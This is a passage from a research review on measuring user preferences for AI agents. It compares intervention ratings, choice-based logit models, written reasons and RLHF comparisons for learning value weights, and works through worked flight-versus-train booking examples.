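### Instructions on when to intervene

Researchers often tell participants what should count as a reason to intervene. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) had five students with driving licences supervise a simulated car. The screen showed the path the car was likely to take over the next second. The researchers told the students to take over only if that path looked unsafe, illegal or inconsistent with what they wanted to do, and to put safety first, then guide the car towards their own driving preferences.

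Under these instructions, a student might take over because the car was about to crash or because it was driving too timidly for their taste. The training data contain the situation and the actions, but not why the student took over. The display also showed paths leading to a collision in red and safe paths in green, so it warned students about danger but not about driving they would merely dislike.

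When a student corrects the car, the method assumes the correction is better than the car's action at that moment and at each of the next four predicted positions. One correction therefore produces five comparisons, although the student made only one of them. Extending the assumption to more positions eventually made the car perform worse, because a correction that suits one position may not suit a later one.

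After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control, the car completed 76% of its test drives. The best competing method completed 46%, with 4,900 steps under human control. These figures measure whether the car reached its destination, not whether it drove as the student liked. Cai and colleagues got a similar result, 80%, with an automatic supervisor that took over only when the predicted path was unsafe or too slow. The method can therefore score well without learning anyone's personal preferences.

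Instructions can determine whether a user intervenes over a given shortfall. Suppose an assistant chooses a flight for two users who would each be 0.21 better off with the train. The user told to stop the assistant only if it breaks a rule lets the flight stand, while the user told to stop it whenever they would have chosen differently cancels the flight. In effect, the researcher has set part of each user's threshold for intervening.

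Intervention rates from different studies are hard to compare. Participants in *MILE* chose how often to take over, whereas Modgil told third-party annotators that intervening should be the exception. A lower rate in one study may reflect its instructions more than the quality of the system.

### Errors that people let through

Researchers can tell when a missing intervention is a mistake if they give participants tasks with a known correct result. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, did this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. An assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could change the assistant's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

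The plans for three of the tasks had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97%, depending on the task and group, said they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. He et al. suggest the plans looked convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

In the trip-planning task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could change its actions ended up with a correct trip 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for those who couldn't. Most of those who could intervene still got the wrong trip. They weren't generally reluctant to intervene, since 114 of the 124 changed an action at least once during the study.

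Participants also intervened when nothing was wrong. Editing reduced the average quality of the plan in all three tasks where the original plan was correct. In the alarm-setting task, the share of correct results was 89–95% in the groups that couldn't edit the plan and 75–82% in those that could. A researcher who treated every edit as a sign of a bad plan would have misjudged some good plans.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so these error rates don't describe today's assistants. Participants also had little to lose, since the payments were simulated and the bonus for a correct result was only £0.05. People might watch more closely if an assistant were spending their own money. But the study shows that participants can overlook errors even when they are supposed to be checking for them.

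### When an agent should stop and ask

Participants in the previous study who took part in the agent's planning or execution reported a greater mental load and were less confident at the stage where they were involved. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a schedule of checks that minimises the total time a task takes.

The researchers first watched eight people use AI agents on five tasks each. When a result was wrong, people typically searched the agent's history for the first error, explained how to fix it and waited for the agent to redo the work. Frequent checks take time, but infrequent checks leave more to search and redo after an error. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. The researchers' model places checks based on the reliability of each step and the time needed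 for checking, searching and redoing.

In a test with 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with the scheduled checks. Each participant tried both arrangements, so this comparison is better controlled than the one for PlowPilot. However, it doesn't show that the model chose good moments to check, because the study didn't compare its schedule with evenly spaced checks.

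The model also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, but when they depend on preferences, they often aren't. In the initial study, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that was slightly more expensive but had better transport connections. Zhou and colleagues note that this wasn't objectively wrong, and that such ambiguity made hotel booking errors harder to identify. For a user who had already settled how much price and transport mattered, the hotel might have been the best choice or a clear mistake.

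People may object to a result without correcting the agent. In three trials with a cooking game, participants noticed that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original error, because they expected the agent to correct itself later. In two document-processing trials, people downloaded the file and fixed it themselves. A log of corrections to the agent would not include these objections.

### Whether ratings predict interventions

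None of these five studies was designed to ask people whether they would intervene and then record whether the same people did, so they can't show whether hypothetical intervention ratings predict real interventions. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, because some participants both said whether they trusted the assistant and could change its actions. But the main analysis doesn't test whether a person's trust predicted their own interventions, and trusting a plan isn't the same as saying you would leave it alone.

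Hypothetical ratings probably overstate how often people would intervene, because the question draws attention to the decision and answering takes almost no effort. If some users pay more attention than others, the ratings could also be wrong about which users would intervene more often. Ana had a 90% chance of saying that she would "probably" or "certainly" step in over the flight, and Ben had a 14% chance. Suppose these are also their chances of intervening once they notice a booking, but Ana notices only 10% of bookings and Ben notices 90%. Ana would then intervene 9% of the time and Ben about 13%.

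Ratings could also understate how often people intervene. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues sometimes left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, until they saw the agent acting against it. Others took over in advance because the agent had already failed at the same task. Someone rating a brief description may not think of the brand and has not seen the agent fail.

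A direct test would have the same people rate described decisions and later supervise an agent making similar ones. When a participant let a decision stand, researchers could ask whether they had noticed it. This would help distinguish approval from inattention, although participants who were asked too often would learn to watch more closely. Without such a test, an intervention rating is better evidence that someone objects to a decision than that they would act to stop it.

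## How value weights are learned, and how far they can be trusted

A log or a rating reflects a user's attention and dislike of making changes as well as their preferences. A researcher with a separate estimate of the user's value weights could calculate a decision's shortfall directly. Researchers obtain such estimates by asking people, recording their choices, reading their reasons or inferring the weights from longer stretches of behaviour. Each method assumes something about how people express what they want.

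### Asking people directly

The most direct way to learn value weights is to give people a questionnaire about their values or sliders to set the weights themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried both to reorder people's own Twitter feeds in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They used 19 values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. The program then ranked the posts by their weighted totals, as the assistant does with travel options. Weights ran from −1 to 1, so users could also ask to see fewer posts expressing a given value.

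In the first experiment, 141 people answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then ranked each person's feed by one of that person's four highest-scoring values, with a weight of 1 for that value and 0 for the rest. They showed this feed beside Twitter's own ranking and asked which contained more content reflecting the value. Over four rounds, each with a different value, participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with some values, such as caring (89.7%), than with others, such as freedom to determine one's own actions (62.0%).

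In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders and watched their feed change. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. They then tried to pick out feeds ranked by their own weights. People who moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more than one succeeded 61.5% of the time. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, then those who moved one slider actually recognised their own feed about 45% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so about 23% of the time.

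These results show that the program acted on the weights in a way people could often notice, but not that the weights were right. Someone who overstated their interest in tradition would still recognise a feed that emphasised it. The feed was also compared with very different ones, ordered by Twitter's ranking or, in an additional check, at random. A traveller could probably distinguish an assistant that gives emissions a weight of 0.5 from one that ignores them, but perhaps not from one that gives them 0.35.

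The questionnaire and slider results were also rather different, with an average correlation of 0.39 among the 47 people who could move every slider. Both could still be accurate, because a person can value achievement in their own life without wanting to read about other people's promotions. But the difference is a reason not to use weights from a general questionnaire for a specific task.

### Estimating weights from choices

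People who can't put a number on emissions can still choose between a flight and a train. The usual model of such choices is the logit, which assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher total but don't always do so:

P(flight) = logistic(β × (flight's total − train's total))

β represents how closely the choices follow the totals. With the assistant's learned weights, the difference is 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14. If β is 10, the probability of choosing the flight is logistic(1.4) = 0.80. If β is 0, the choice is a coin toss, and if β is 50, the person almost always takes the flight.

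To estimate the weights, a researcher collects many choices and finds the weights that make those choices most probable. The flight scores 0.3 higher than the train on cost, 0.8 lower on emissions and 0.5 higher on speed, so the expression inside the logistic function is:

β × (0.3 × cost weight − 0.8 × emissions weight + 0.5 × speed weight)

β multiplies every weight, so the choices can reveal only the products. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and a β of 10, the products are 5, 2 and 3. Weights twice as large and a β of 5 would give the same products, and therefore the same probability for every possible choice. No amount of data can distinguish the two.

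Researchers set the scale of the weights by convention. If they require the weights to add up to 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and β is 10. If they set β to 1, as an ordinary logistic regression does, the weights are 5, 2 and 3. The ratios between the weights are the same either way.

The convention matters when researchers compare people. Suppose a second user's products are 10, 4 and 6. If β is set to 1, this user seems to care twice as much as the first about everything. If the weights add up to 1 instead, both users have the same weights, but the second chooses more consistently and would take the flight 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the first. The convention also sets the units of the shortfall. For a user with a β of 10, setting β to 1 would change the flight's shortfall under the true weights from 0.21 to 2.1.

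Choices must also vary enough to separate one consideration from another. If the flight always beats the train by 0.3 on cost and 0.5 on speed, a user who keeps flying may care about cost, speed or both.

A similar difficulty may explain some odd results in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. Its annotators compared 1,130 pairs of plans for repairing harm that an AI agent had caused. They rated each plan from 1 to 5 on eight attributes and chose the one they would want the agent to carry out. In the fitted logit model, an extra point for speed increased the odds of choosing a plan by 29%, and an extra point for focus by 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness reduced the odds by 27%. The other five attributes, including the likelihood of success, had no clear effect.

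Overlap between the ratings is a more plausible explanation for these weights than annotators disliking thoroughness and not caring whether a plan would work. If they gave high marks for focus to the plans they expected to succeed, the regression would have difficulty separating the effects of the two attributes. Thorough plans may also have seemed complicated in ways that the speed and focus ratings didn't fully capture. A coefficient near zero is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about an attribute.

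### Combining choices with reasons

Someone who installs solar panels may want to reduce emissions, save money or both, and the choice alone doesn't reveal which. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) therefore combined people's choices with their written reasons. The data came from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies. Of these, 876 explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 reasons. Annotators marked the values mentioned in each reason, and the researchers used the five most common values.

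The first step in ranking a person's values from choices alone was to decide which values were relevant to each policy. A value counted as relevant if participants mentioned it in at least 20 of the reasons they gave for that policy. Each value's score was the total number of points the person gave to the policies it was relevant to. The table shows the result for someone who gave the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. The last column applies a correction described below.

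| Value | Relevant policies | Points from choices | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | All six | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 30 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every policy, so it receives all 100 points however a person divides them. This method would rank it first, or tied for first, for everyone in the consultation, including people who didn't care about cost.

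Written reasons can correct such errors. Suppose this person gave a reason only for supporting policy 3, which leaves energy to the market, and mentioned only leadership. That reason conflicts with the ranking inferred from their choices, which puts cost-effectiveness and cooperation above leadership. One of the methods that Liscio and colleagues propose resolves the conflict in favour of the reason. It assumes that cost-effectiveness and cooperation played no part in the person's support for policy 3 and subtracts that policy's 30 points from each, which moves cooperation from second place to fourth.

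Another method looks for conflicts between a person's reasons. If someone supports policy 1 because they value leadership and policy 2 because they value self-determination, the method stops counting self-determination towards policy 1 and leadership towards policy 2. Of two simpler methods, one counts how often a person mentions each value, and the other uses the reasons only to break ties.

Liscio and colleagues found that resolving conflicts improved the estimates. However, they judged the estimates by how well they matched those of human evaluators who had not made the choices. Agreement with these evaluators shows that an estimate is a reasonable reading of what someone wrote, but not that the person would accept it.

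The researchers also proposed asking participants to check the program's interpretation of their reasons, starting with the participants whose choices and reasons conflicted most. They tested this using existing annotations in place of participants' answers. Choosing participants this way worked about as well as standard methods of deciding whom to ask.

Giving priority to reasons rests on the philosophical claim that a value that guided a deliberate choice will appear in the person's explanation of it. But people often leave out what they take for granted. Someone who thinks it obvious that public money should be well spent may not write it down, and the correction would then treat cost as unimportant to them.

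A ranking also contains less information than a set of weights. Suppose two travellers both rank cost first, emissions second and speed third. The one with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 should take the train, while the one with weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 should take the flight.

### Learning what a value means

So far, the scores for each option have been fixed, but users may also disagree with those. The assistant gives the flight 0.9 for speed. A user who counts the trip to the airport and the queue for security might give it only 0.4, the same as the train. With the assistant's weights, the flight would then total 0.54 and the train 0.55, so this user would choose the train. An assistant that kept its original score might overestimate how much the user cares about emissions.

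*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to learn both the scores and the weights. The system learns the scores from comparisons that concern one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. It looks for a scoring rule that gives the preferred route the higher score. The score for a sequence of actions is the sum of the scores for its steps. The system learns the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and searches for weights that would make that behaviour the best available.

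Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that many different weights can explain the same behaviour. If the weights on cost and speed stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, a user who always takes the train could have any emissions weight above 0.32. The flight's shortfall is 0.09 if that weight is 0.4, and 0.56 if it is 0.8. The system could therefore predict every trip correctly without giving a reliable estimate of how strongly the user would object to a flight.

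In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) warn that a system that learns only from behaviour may learn which options are best without learning how to evaluate the others. Their method therefore learns from comparisons between options, both on each value separately and overall. Since every pair is compared overall, the system also learns how people compare options they wouldn't choose.

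This second method, which is for groups, assumes that people largely agree on what each value means but weight the values differently, with each person's weights adding up to 1. The system sorts people into clusters and learns one set of weights for each cluster. More clusters can fit individuals better but are harder to tell apart. With too few clusters, the system may give a user the weights of a group that resembles them on most trips but not on the one the assistant is booking.

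Both teams tested their methods in simulations. The first team used a firefighting scenario and a route-choice problem inspired by Shanghai's road network, where correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. Simulations let researchers compare the learned weights with the agents' actual weights, which is impossible with people. But the researchers gave the simulated agents stable weights, and real users may not have them.

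### Choices compared with written instructions

Users of AI assistants usually state their preferences in writing. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an assistant could learn more from people's choices. The 267 participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received the first 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Each then predicted the second set of choices. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions because their bonuses could depend on the agents' choices.

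| What the prediction was based on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The economic model assumes that people weigh risk and reward consistently, with logit errors. This simple model was about as accurate as the AI agent that saw the choices, and it also gives an interpretable measure of risk aversion. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if the choices came from the harder problems or from those designed to reveal inconsistencies.

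Choices did three percentage points better than instructions, a small but statistically significant difference. Much of it seems to come from the difficulty of writing good instructions, since instructions the AI wrote from the same choices did nearly as well as the choices themselves. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546.

Choices led to better predictions for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. About three-quarters of participants therefore conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices as through instructions. But each person's score was based on only 13 predictions, so one correct prediction changes it by 7.7 percentage points, and many people may have landed in their group by luck.

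Participants also chose which agent would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted their choices better, which isn't significantly different from guessing. Ellis and Huang attribute this to mistaken beliefs, and participants did overestimate the difference between the agents. But the real difference was often a single lottery, so even a well-informed person would have trouble picking the better predictor.

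Some participants made choices that no fixed set of preferences can explain under expected utility theory. One problem offered a smaller prize for certain or an 80% chance of a larger one. Another offered a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger one. The second problem divides both probabilities by four, so under expected utility a person should pick the same prize in both, but people often switch. The researchers checked for four such reversals. Each reversal a participant showed was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 points for predictions from choices. Among participants with no reversals, predictions from choices were not significantly more accurate than predictions from instructions.

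The experiment measured attitudes to risk, with the probabilities and prizes shown on screen. Past travel bookings would be harder to interpret. A user may have flown ten times because there was no train, in which case a single sentence from them about emissions would be better evidence of their preferences than the bookings.

When a user's past choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Different models could therefore make different decisions for the same user, even with the same history and instructions.

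### How the question changes the answer

To learn weights from people's comparisons, a system has to assume how people make those comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether researchers could bring people's answers closer to the assumption in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Participants watched pairs of clips in which a vehicle drove around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

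There are at least two reasonable ways to compare such clips. One is to add up the points each vehicle has collected so far. The other is to add up how far each of its moves fell short of the best available one, a total the researchers call regret. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from its destination may have more points but also more regret. If a person judges by regret and the system assumes they are counting points, it will conclude that they care too much about coins.

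The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, so they knew what the participants were supposed to value. They then tried three ways of influencing the comparisons:

- **Showing the calculation.** One group of 39 people saw the points for each clip, another group of 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. In both of the first two groups, answers fitted the intended model better than the control group's answers did.
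- **Training people.** Groups of 10 learned to judge by points or by regret, and a control group of 10 had no such training. Training improved the fit to both models. When people trained in this game then judged clips from a different game, only training on points still had a clear effect.
- **Rewording the question.** Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question designed for one of the models also improved the fit, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

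Showing people the calculation isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the weights the researcher wants to learn. Training people is practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game exhausted them. In the new game, untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the points model. This suggests that the more common assumption, that people count points, is often wrong.

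A better fit also didn't always produce better learned weights. When people had trained on regret, the system more often learned a scoring rule that led to nearly optimal driving. Training people on points gave comparatively poor results, even though their answers fitted the points model better than the control group's did.

The changes in people's answers can't reflect different goals, because everyone had learned the same scoring rules. With a real user, nobody would know the rules in advance, so if training the user to compare trips in a certain way changed the learned weight on emissions from 0.2 to 0.5, a researcher couldn't easily tell whether the training had helped the user express an existing preference or given them a new one.

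### Weights that depend on the situation

A user may care most about cost when booking a holiday and most about speed when visiting a sick relative. One set of weights would be wrong for at least one of these trips. To test whether weights vary with context in this way, the harm-recovery study used a statistical model to represent each scenario as a mixture of ten topics. It then estimated how much each attribute's effect on people's choices varied with the topic.

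They report, for example, that focus mattered more in scenarios about energy use in cloud computing, and that communication mattered more in scenarios about automatically granting people access to systems. But the individual estimates are hard to interpret, for much the same reason that β is. Topic shares add up to 1 in this kind of model, so adding 0.1 to an attribute's effect in every topic and subtracting 0.1 from its general effect would leave every prediction unchanged. This may be why focus has a positive estimate in all ten topics, although it can't matter more than usual in all of them.

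Differences between topics avoid this problem, and they do suggest that the weights changed:

| Attribute | Cloud energy | Granting access |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Communication | 0.09 | 0.31 |

In one kind of scenario, one attribute became more influential and the other less. If people had only chosen more consistently there (a change in β), both attributes should have become more influential. The researchers found no reliable variation for comprehensiveness or side harms.

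The size of these changes is uncertain. The researchers analysed each attribute separately, so a change that seems to concern communication could be due to another attribute that often occurs with it. The reported margins of error are also narrower than those for the overall weights, even though each topic makes up only part of the data. This may mean that the fitting method kept the estimates artificially stable.

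The estimates also average over people who often disagreed. Two annotators judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.15). The researchers attribute this to real differences in what people value, but without repeat ratings they can't rule out carelessness or confusion. If the differences are real, weights learned from the whole group may not describe any particular user, even if they account for the topic.

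## Comparing intervention ratings with learned weights

Learned weights and intervention ratings are both imperfect evidence of what a user wants, but a researcher can check one against the other. If the weights are roughly right, the user should object more strongly to decisions that fall further short when judged by those weights. Nobody seems to have published this comparison with graded intervention ratings, although several studies have done parts of it.

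### Setting up the comparison

The researcher needs two sets of decisions. They use the first to learn each user's weights, for example by fitting the choice logit to choices between trips. The second contains new bookings, and they use the learned weights to predict the shortfall of each one. They should record these predictions before anyone rates a booking, so that they can't adjust the weights to suit the ratings.

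Users then see each booking with its alternatives and give it an intervention rating from 1 to 4. They shouldn't see the weights, the totals or the assistant's reasons, because a good explanation can lead them to approve a booking they wouldn't have chosen. The instructions should also state how much effort a change would take, and this should be the same for every booking. Otherwise a low rating might only mean that the booking was hard to change.

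Each rating has to be about a single decision. *Morae* (2025), a study of agents that operate apps for people, counted how many of each agent's decisions matched the user's preferences and asked users how satisfied they were with the agent's choices. But participants gave one satisfaction rating per agent, so nobody can tell which decisions pleased or annoyed them.

The last step is to fit the ordered logit to the ratings, with predicted shortfall as the predictor and separate thresholds for each person. Suppose Ana and Ben, whose thresholds for answering 3 or 4 are 0.10 and 0.30, each rate two bookings, and that both have noise of 0.05:

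| | Predicted shortfall | Chance of answering 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, first booking | 0.05 | 27% |
| Ana, second booking | 0.15 | 73% |
| Ben, first booking | 0.20 | 12% |
| Ben, second booking | 0.30 | 50% |

Ben's bookings are worse on average than Ana's, but he is less likely to object. A researcher who assumed everyone had the same thresholds might conclude that predicted shortfalls hardly matter, even though Ana and Ben each objected more to the worse of their own two bookings.

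The fitted model should also predict ratings that the researcher held back. A suitable baseline is a model that uses only each person's thresholds. This baseline may already predict well, because some people are much stricter than others, and the weights are useful only if they improve on it.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) tested its weights in a similar way, although it studied how people update their beliefs after learning about social situations. The researchers fitted the weights to 15 scenarios at a time and predicted responses to a sixteenth. They also fitted one set of weights to four experiments about food and applied it unchanged to two experiments about other things, re-estimating only the parameters for how people responded. The equivalent for bookings would be to keep the weights fixed and re-estimate only the thresholds and noise.

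### The zero-shortfall trap

An assistant that follows its learned weights always picks the option with the highest total, so its shortfall by those weights is zero. Suppose a user rates 50 of its bookings and would probably or certainly intervene in 15 of them. The predicted shortfall is zero for all 50, so it can't explain why the user objected to some and not others. The ratings still show how often the user is unhappy, but they can't be used to test whether larger predicted shortfalls lead to stronger objections.

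One remedy is to include decisions the assistant wouldn't have made. The train has a predicted shortfall of 0.14 under the learned weights. The table shows how likely a user with Ana's threshold is to answer 3 or 4 for each booking.

| Booking shown | If the learned weights are right | If the user's true weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 12% (shortfall 0) | 90% (shortfall 0.21) |
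| Train | 69% (shortfall 0.14) | 12% (shortfall 0) |

If the assistant has misjudged the user, the ratings for the two bookings will probably be in the opposite order to the one it predicts. The researcher can avoid misleading participants by telling them that the bookings come from several assistants, which is true if each assistant uses different weights.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) did something similar with simulated driving. Users rated routes optimised for their own learned weights and routes optimised for altered versions of those weights. The researchers restricted some of the alterations to try to keep the driving legal, which is sensible because almost anyone would rate a car that breaks the law poorly. Similarly, a train that is more expensive, slower and more polluting than the flight would be a poor test, because any set of weights would predict that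 users object to it.

Another remedy is to use the margin, the amount by which the chosen option's total exceeds the runner-up's. The flight's margin over the train is 0.14, compared with only 0.025 in the earlier example, where a cheap flight and a train score equally on speed. The assistant estimated the user's emissions weight at 0.20. If the weights on cost and speed stay in their learned ratio, the first booking is wrong for the user when their actual emissions weight exceeds 0.32, and the second is wrong when it exceeds 0.22. A small error in the estimate is therefore enough to make the second booking wrong, so users will probably object more often to bookings with small margins.

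An advantage of using the margin is that the assistant never has to make a booking it scores as worse. But the test is indirect, because the margin predicts objections only if the weights contain errors. If the weights were exactly right, the true shortfall would be zero whatever the margin, so the margin would not predict the ratings. Nor would it predict them if the weights were worthless. A researcher who finds no relationship between margins and ratings therefore can't tell whether the weights are exactly right or worthless without including some deliberately different bookings.

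### How little one acceptance proves

Suppose a user accepts the flight and has no threshold, meaning that they would step in over any shortfall at all. For this user, the flight must be at least as good as the train:

0.3 × cost weight − 0.8 × emissions weight + 0.5 × speed weight ≥ 0

The three weights add up to 1. If the user doesn't care about speed, the cost weight is 1 minus the emissions weight, and the emissions weight can be at most 0.3/1.1 = 0.27. If the user doesn't care about cost, the emissions weight can be at most 0.5/1.3 = 0.38. For everyone else, the limit is between 0.27 and 0.38.

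A user with a threshold of 0.10 accepts the flight even if it falls short by that much, which raises the limits to 0.4/1.1 = 0.36 and 0.6/1.3 = 0.46. The assistant's estimate of 0.20 is consistent with the acceptance, but so are 0 and 0.35. If all combinations of weights were equally likely beforehand, one acceptance would rule out 45% of them for a user with no threshold, 34% for a threshold of 0.10 and 17% for Ben's threshold of 0.30.

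Accepting the same flight ten times puts the same limits on the user's weights as accepting it once. A different trip can narrow them. In the example where the flight and train are equally fast, the flight scores 0.45 higher on cost and 1 lower on emissions. A user with a threshold of 0.10 who accepts that flight has an emissions weight of at most 0.38 if they don't care about speed, and at most 0.10 if they don't care about cost.

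An acceptance and an objection together are more informative than two acceptances. Suppose this user weights cost and speed in a ratio of 3 to 2. If they accept the original flight but object to the cheap one, their emissions weight must be between 0.29 and 0.41. This assumes that their threshold is known and the same for both trips, and that they answer without error. With real users, a researcher would need many such pairs.

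### The ceiling set by unreliable measures

Even correct weights won't correlate perfectly with ratings, because both measures contain random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences instead of such error. A standard formula gives the highest correlation to expect between two measures whose errors are unrelated:

highest correlation = √(reliability of ratings × reliability of predicted shortfalls)

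If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the ceiling is √0.4 = 0.63. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.45 by this ceiling gives 0.71, which estimates the correlation without random error. The weights may therefore be better than the observed correlation suggests.

To estimate the reliability of the ratings, a researcher can ask people to rate some bookings twice. For the predicted shortfalls, they can split each person's choices in half, learn weights from each half and see how well the resulting shortfalls agree. They must then adjust the result upwards, because weights learned from half the choices are less reliable than weights learned from all of them.

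In this example, it is better to improve the ratings first. Averaging two ratings of each booking raises their reliability from 0.50 to 0.67 and the ceiling to 0.73, as long as people aren't repeating a remembered answer. Perfectly reliable weights would raise the ceiling only to 0.71. Both reliabilities also tend to be low when the bookings are all about equally good, which is another reason to deliberately include some that differ in quality.

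Experiments on other kinds of judgement suggest how low the ceiling can be. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed data from 1,682 people who had arranged photographs of faces on a screen, and predicted how far apart each person would place the faces in further trials. The predictions of the best of the simpler models had a correlation of 0.338 with the actual distances. Two halves of a person's own arrangements had a correlation of only 0.309, so by the formula above, even a prediction with no error of its own could have reached only about √0.309 = 0.56.

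### Considerations that the weights leave out

A user may object to a flight because it leaves at five in the morning, which the weights on cost, emissions and speed don't cover. Such objections reduce the correlation even if those three weights are right. If a user rates the same bookings twice and both times objects to them more than the model predicts, the model is probably missing something, and the user may be able to say what it is.

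A missing consideration can also make incorrect weights seem accurate. For example, if a user chooses trains to avoid queuing at airport security, the system may learn too high a weight for emissions. The user will then object to flights, as the system predicts, and the comparison will seem to confirm a concern about emissions that the user doesn't have. Comparing the user's ratings of two flights that differ only in emissions would reveal the mistake.

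Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, argue that asking users whether a response reflects their values confuses alignment with the response's other qualities. When they adapted a language model's advice to people's scores on a values questionnaire, the most effective method raised the correlation between a user's values and those expressed in the advice from 0.13 to 0.52, but lowered an automatic judge's score for reasoning quality from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A user who gave the adapted advice a low rating might therefore be objecting to its reasoning rather than its values.

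Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore had a language model, not the users, rate which values the advice expressed. This keeps users' reactions to other qualities out of the ratings, but the results then show only whether the advice fits a questionnaire, not whether the user would want it. In a study of bookings, researchers could keep the users' ratings, ask separately how competently the assistant had done the job, and include those answers in the model. These answers may also be unreliable, since agreement between raters was very low (kappa = 0.10) when Poole and Jahanbakhsh had people judge the quality of the reasoning in the advice.

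### Shared wording

The ceiling assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but similar wording can make people give matching answers to both. Suppose a questionnaire asks, "How important are low emissions to you?", and the user exaggerates to make a good impression. If the rating question then describes a "high-emissions flight", the same user may say they would certainly step in, to be consistent or to make a good impression again. The two answers would then agree, even though the user might never cancel a real flight.

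To reduce this effect, researchers can learn the weights from choices and describe each booking by its price, duration and kilograms of carbon dioxide, without words such as "green". They can also leave a few weeks between the choices and the ratings. If the correlation is much lower with neutral descriptions than with loaded ones, the loaded wording probably caused part of the correlation.

Automatic ratings can have the same problem. In the study by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, the model that wrote the advice and the model that rated it both received short definitions of the values, so advice could have scored well merely by repeating the terms in them. Human readers found the intended values more prominent in advice written with these definitions than in ordinary advice, but only by 0.19 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

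### Circularity

Many systems learn from interventions, which is a problem if researchers use the same interventions to evaluate the learned weights. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a driver takes over from an automated car and explains why. A language model determines how much to change the weight on each driving feature "to support the intervention". After such an update, the weights should fit the intervention better whether or not they describe the driver's preferences.

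In the flight example, suppose the user objects to the early departure, and the system responds by raising its emissions weight from 0.20 to 0.40 while keeping cost and speed in the same ratio. The flight now has a predicted shortfall of 0.095, so the new weights seem to explain the objection. But the user said nothing about emissions, and on the next trip the assistant may book a slow, expensive train that they don't want.

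The solution is to keep some ratings out of training. It is best to keep out whole trips, because two ratings of the same trip are likely to share whatever was unusual about it. People may also overrate a system they helped train, as with the home-energy agents. In one experiment in *MILE*, each participant corrected a robot during five attempts at a task, then saw the robot after the researchers had retrained it on those corrections. Participants in the study also rated the retrained robots. A blind comparison with somebody else's robot would again test whether having taught a robot leads people to overrate it.

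### Whose weights predict the ratings

A user's weights may predict their ratings only because most people dislike the same bookings. To check this, a researcher can repeat the analysis with the weights of another participant, chosen at random. If those weights predict the user's ratings just as well, the system has learned what people generally want but nothing specific to this user.

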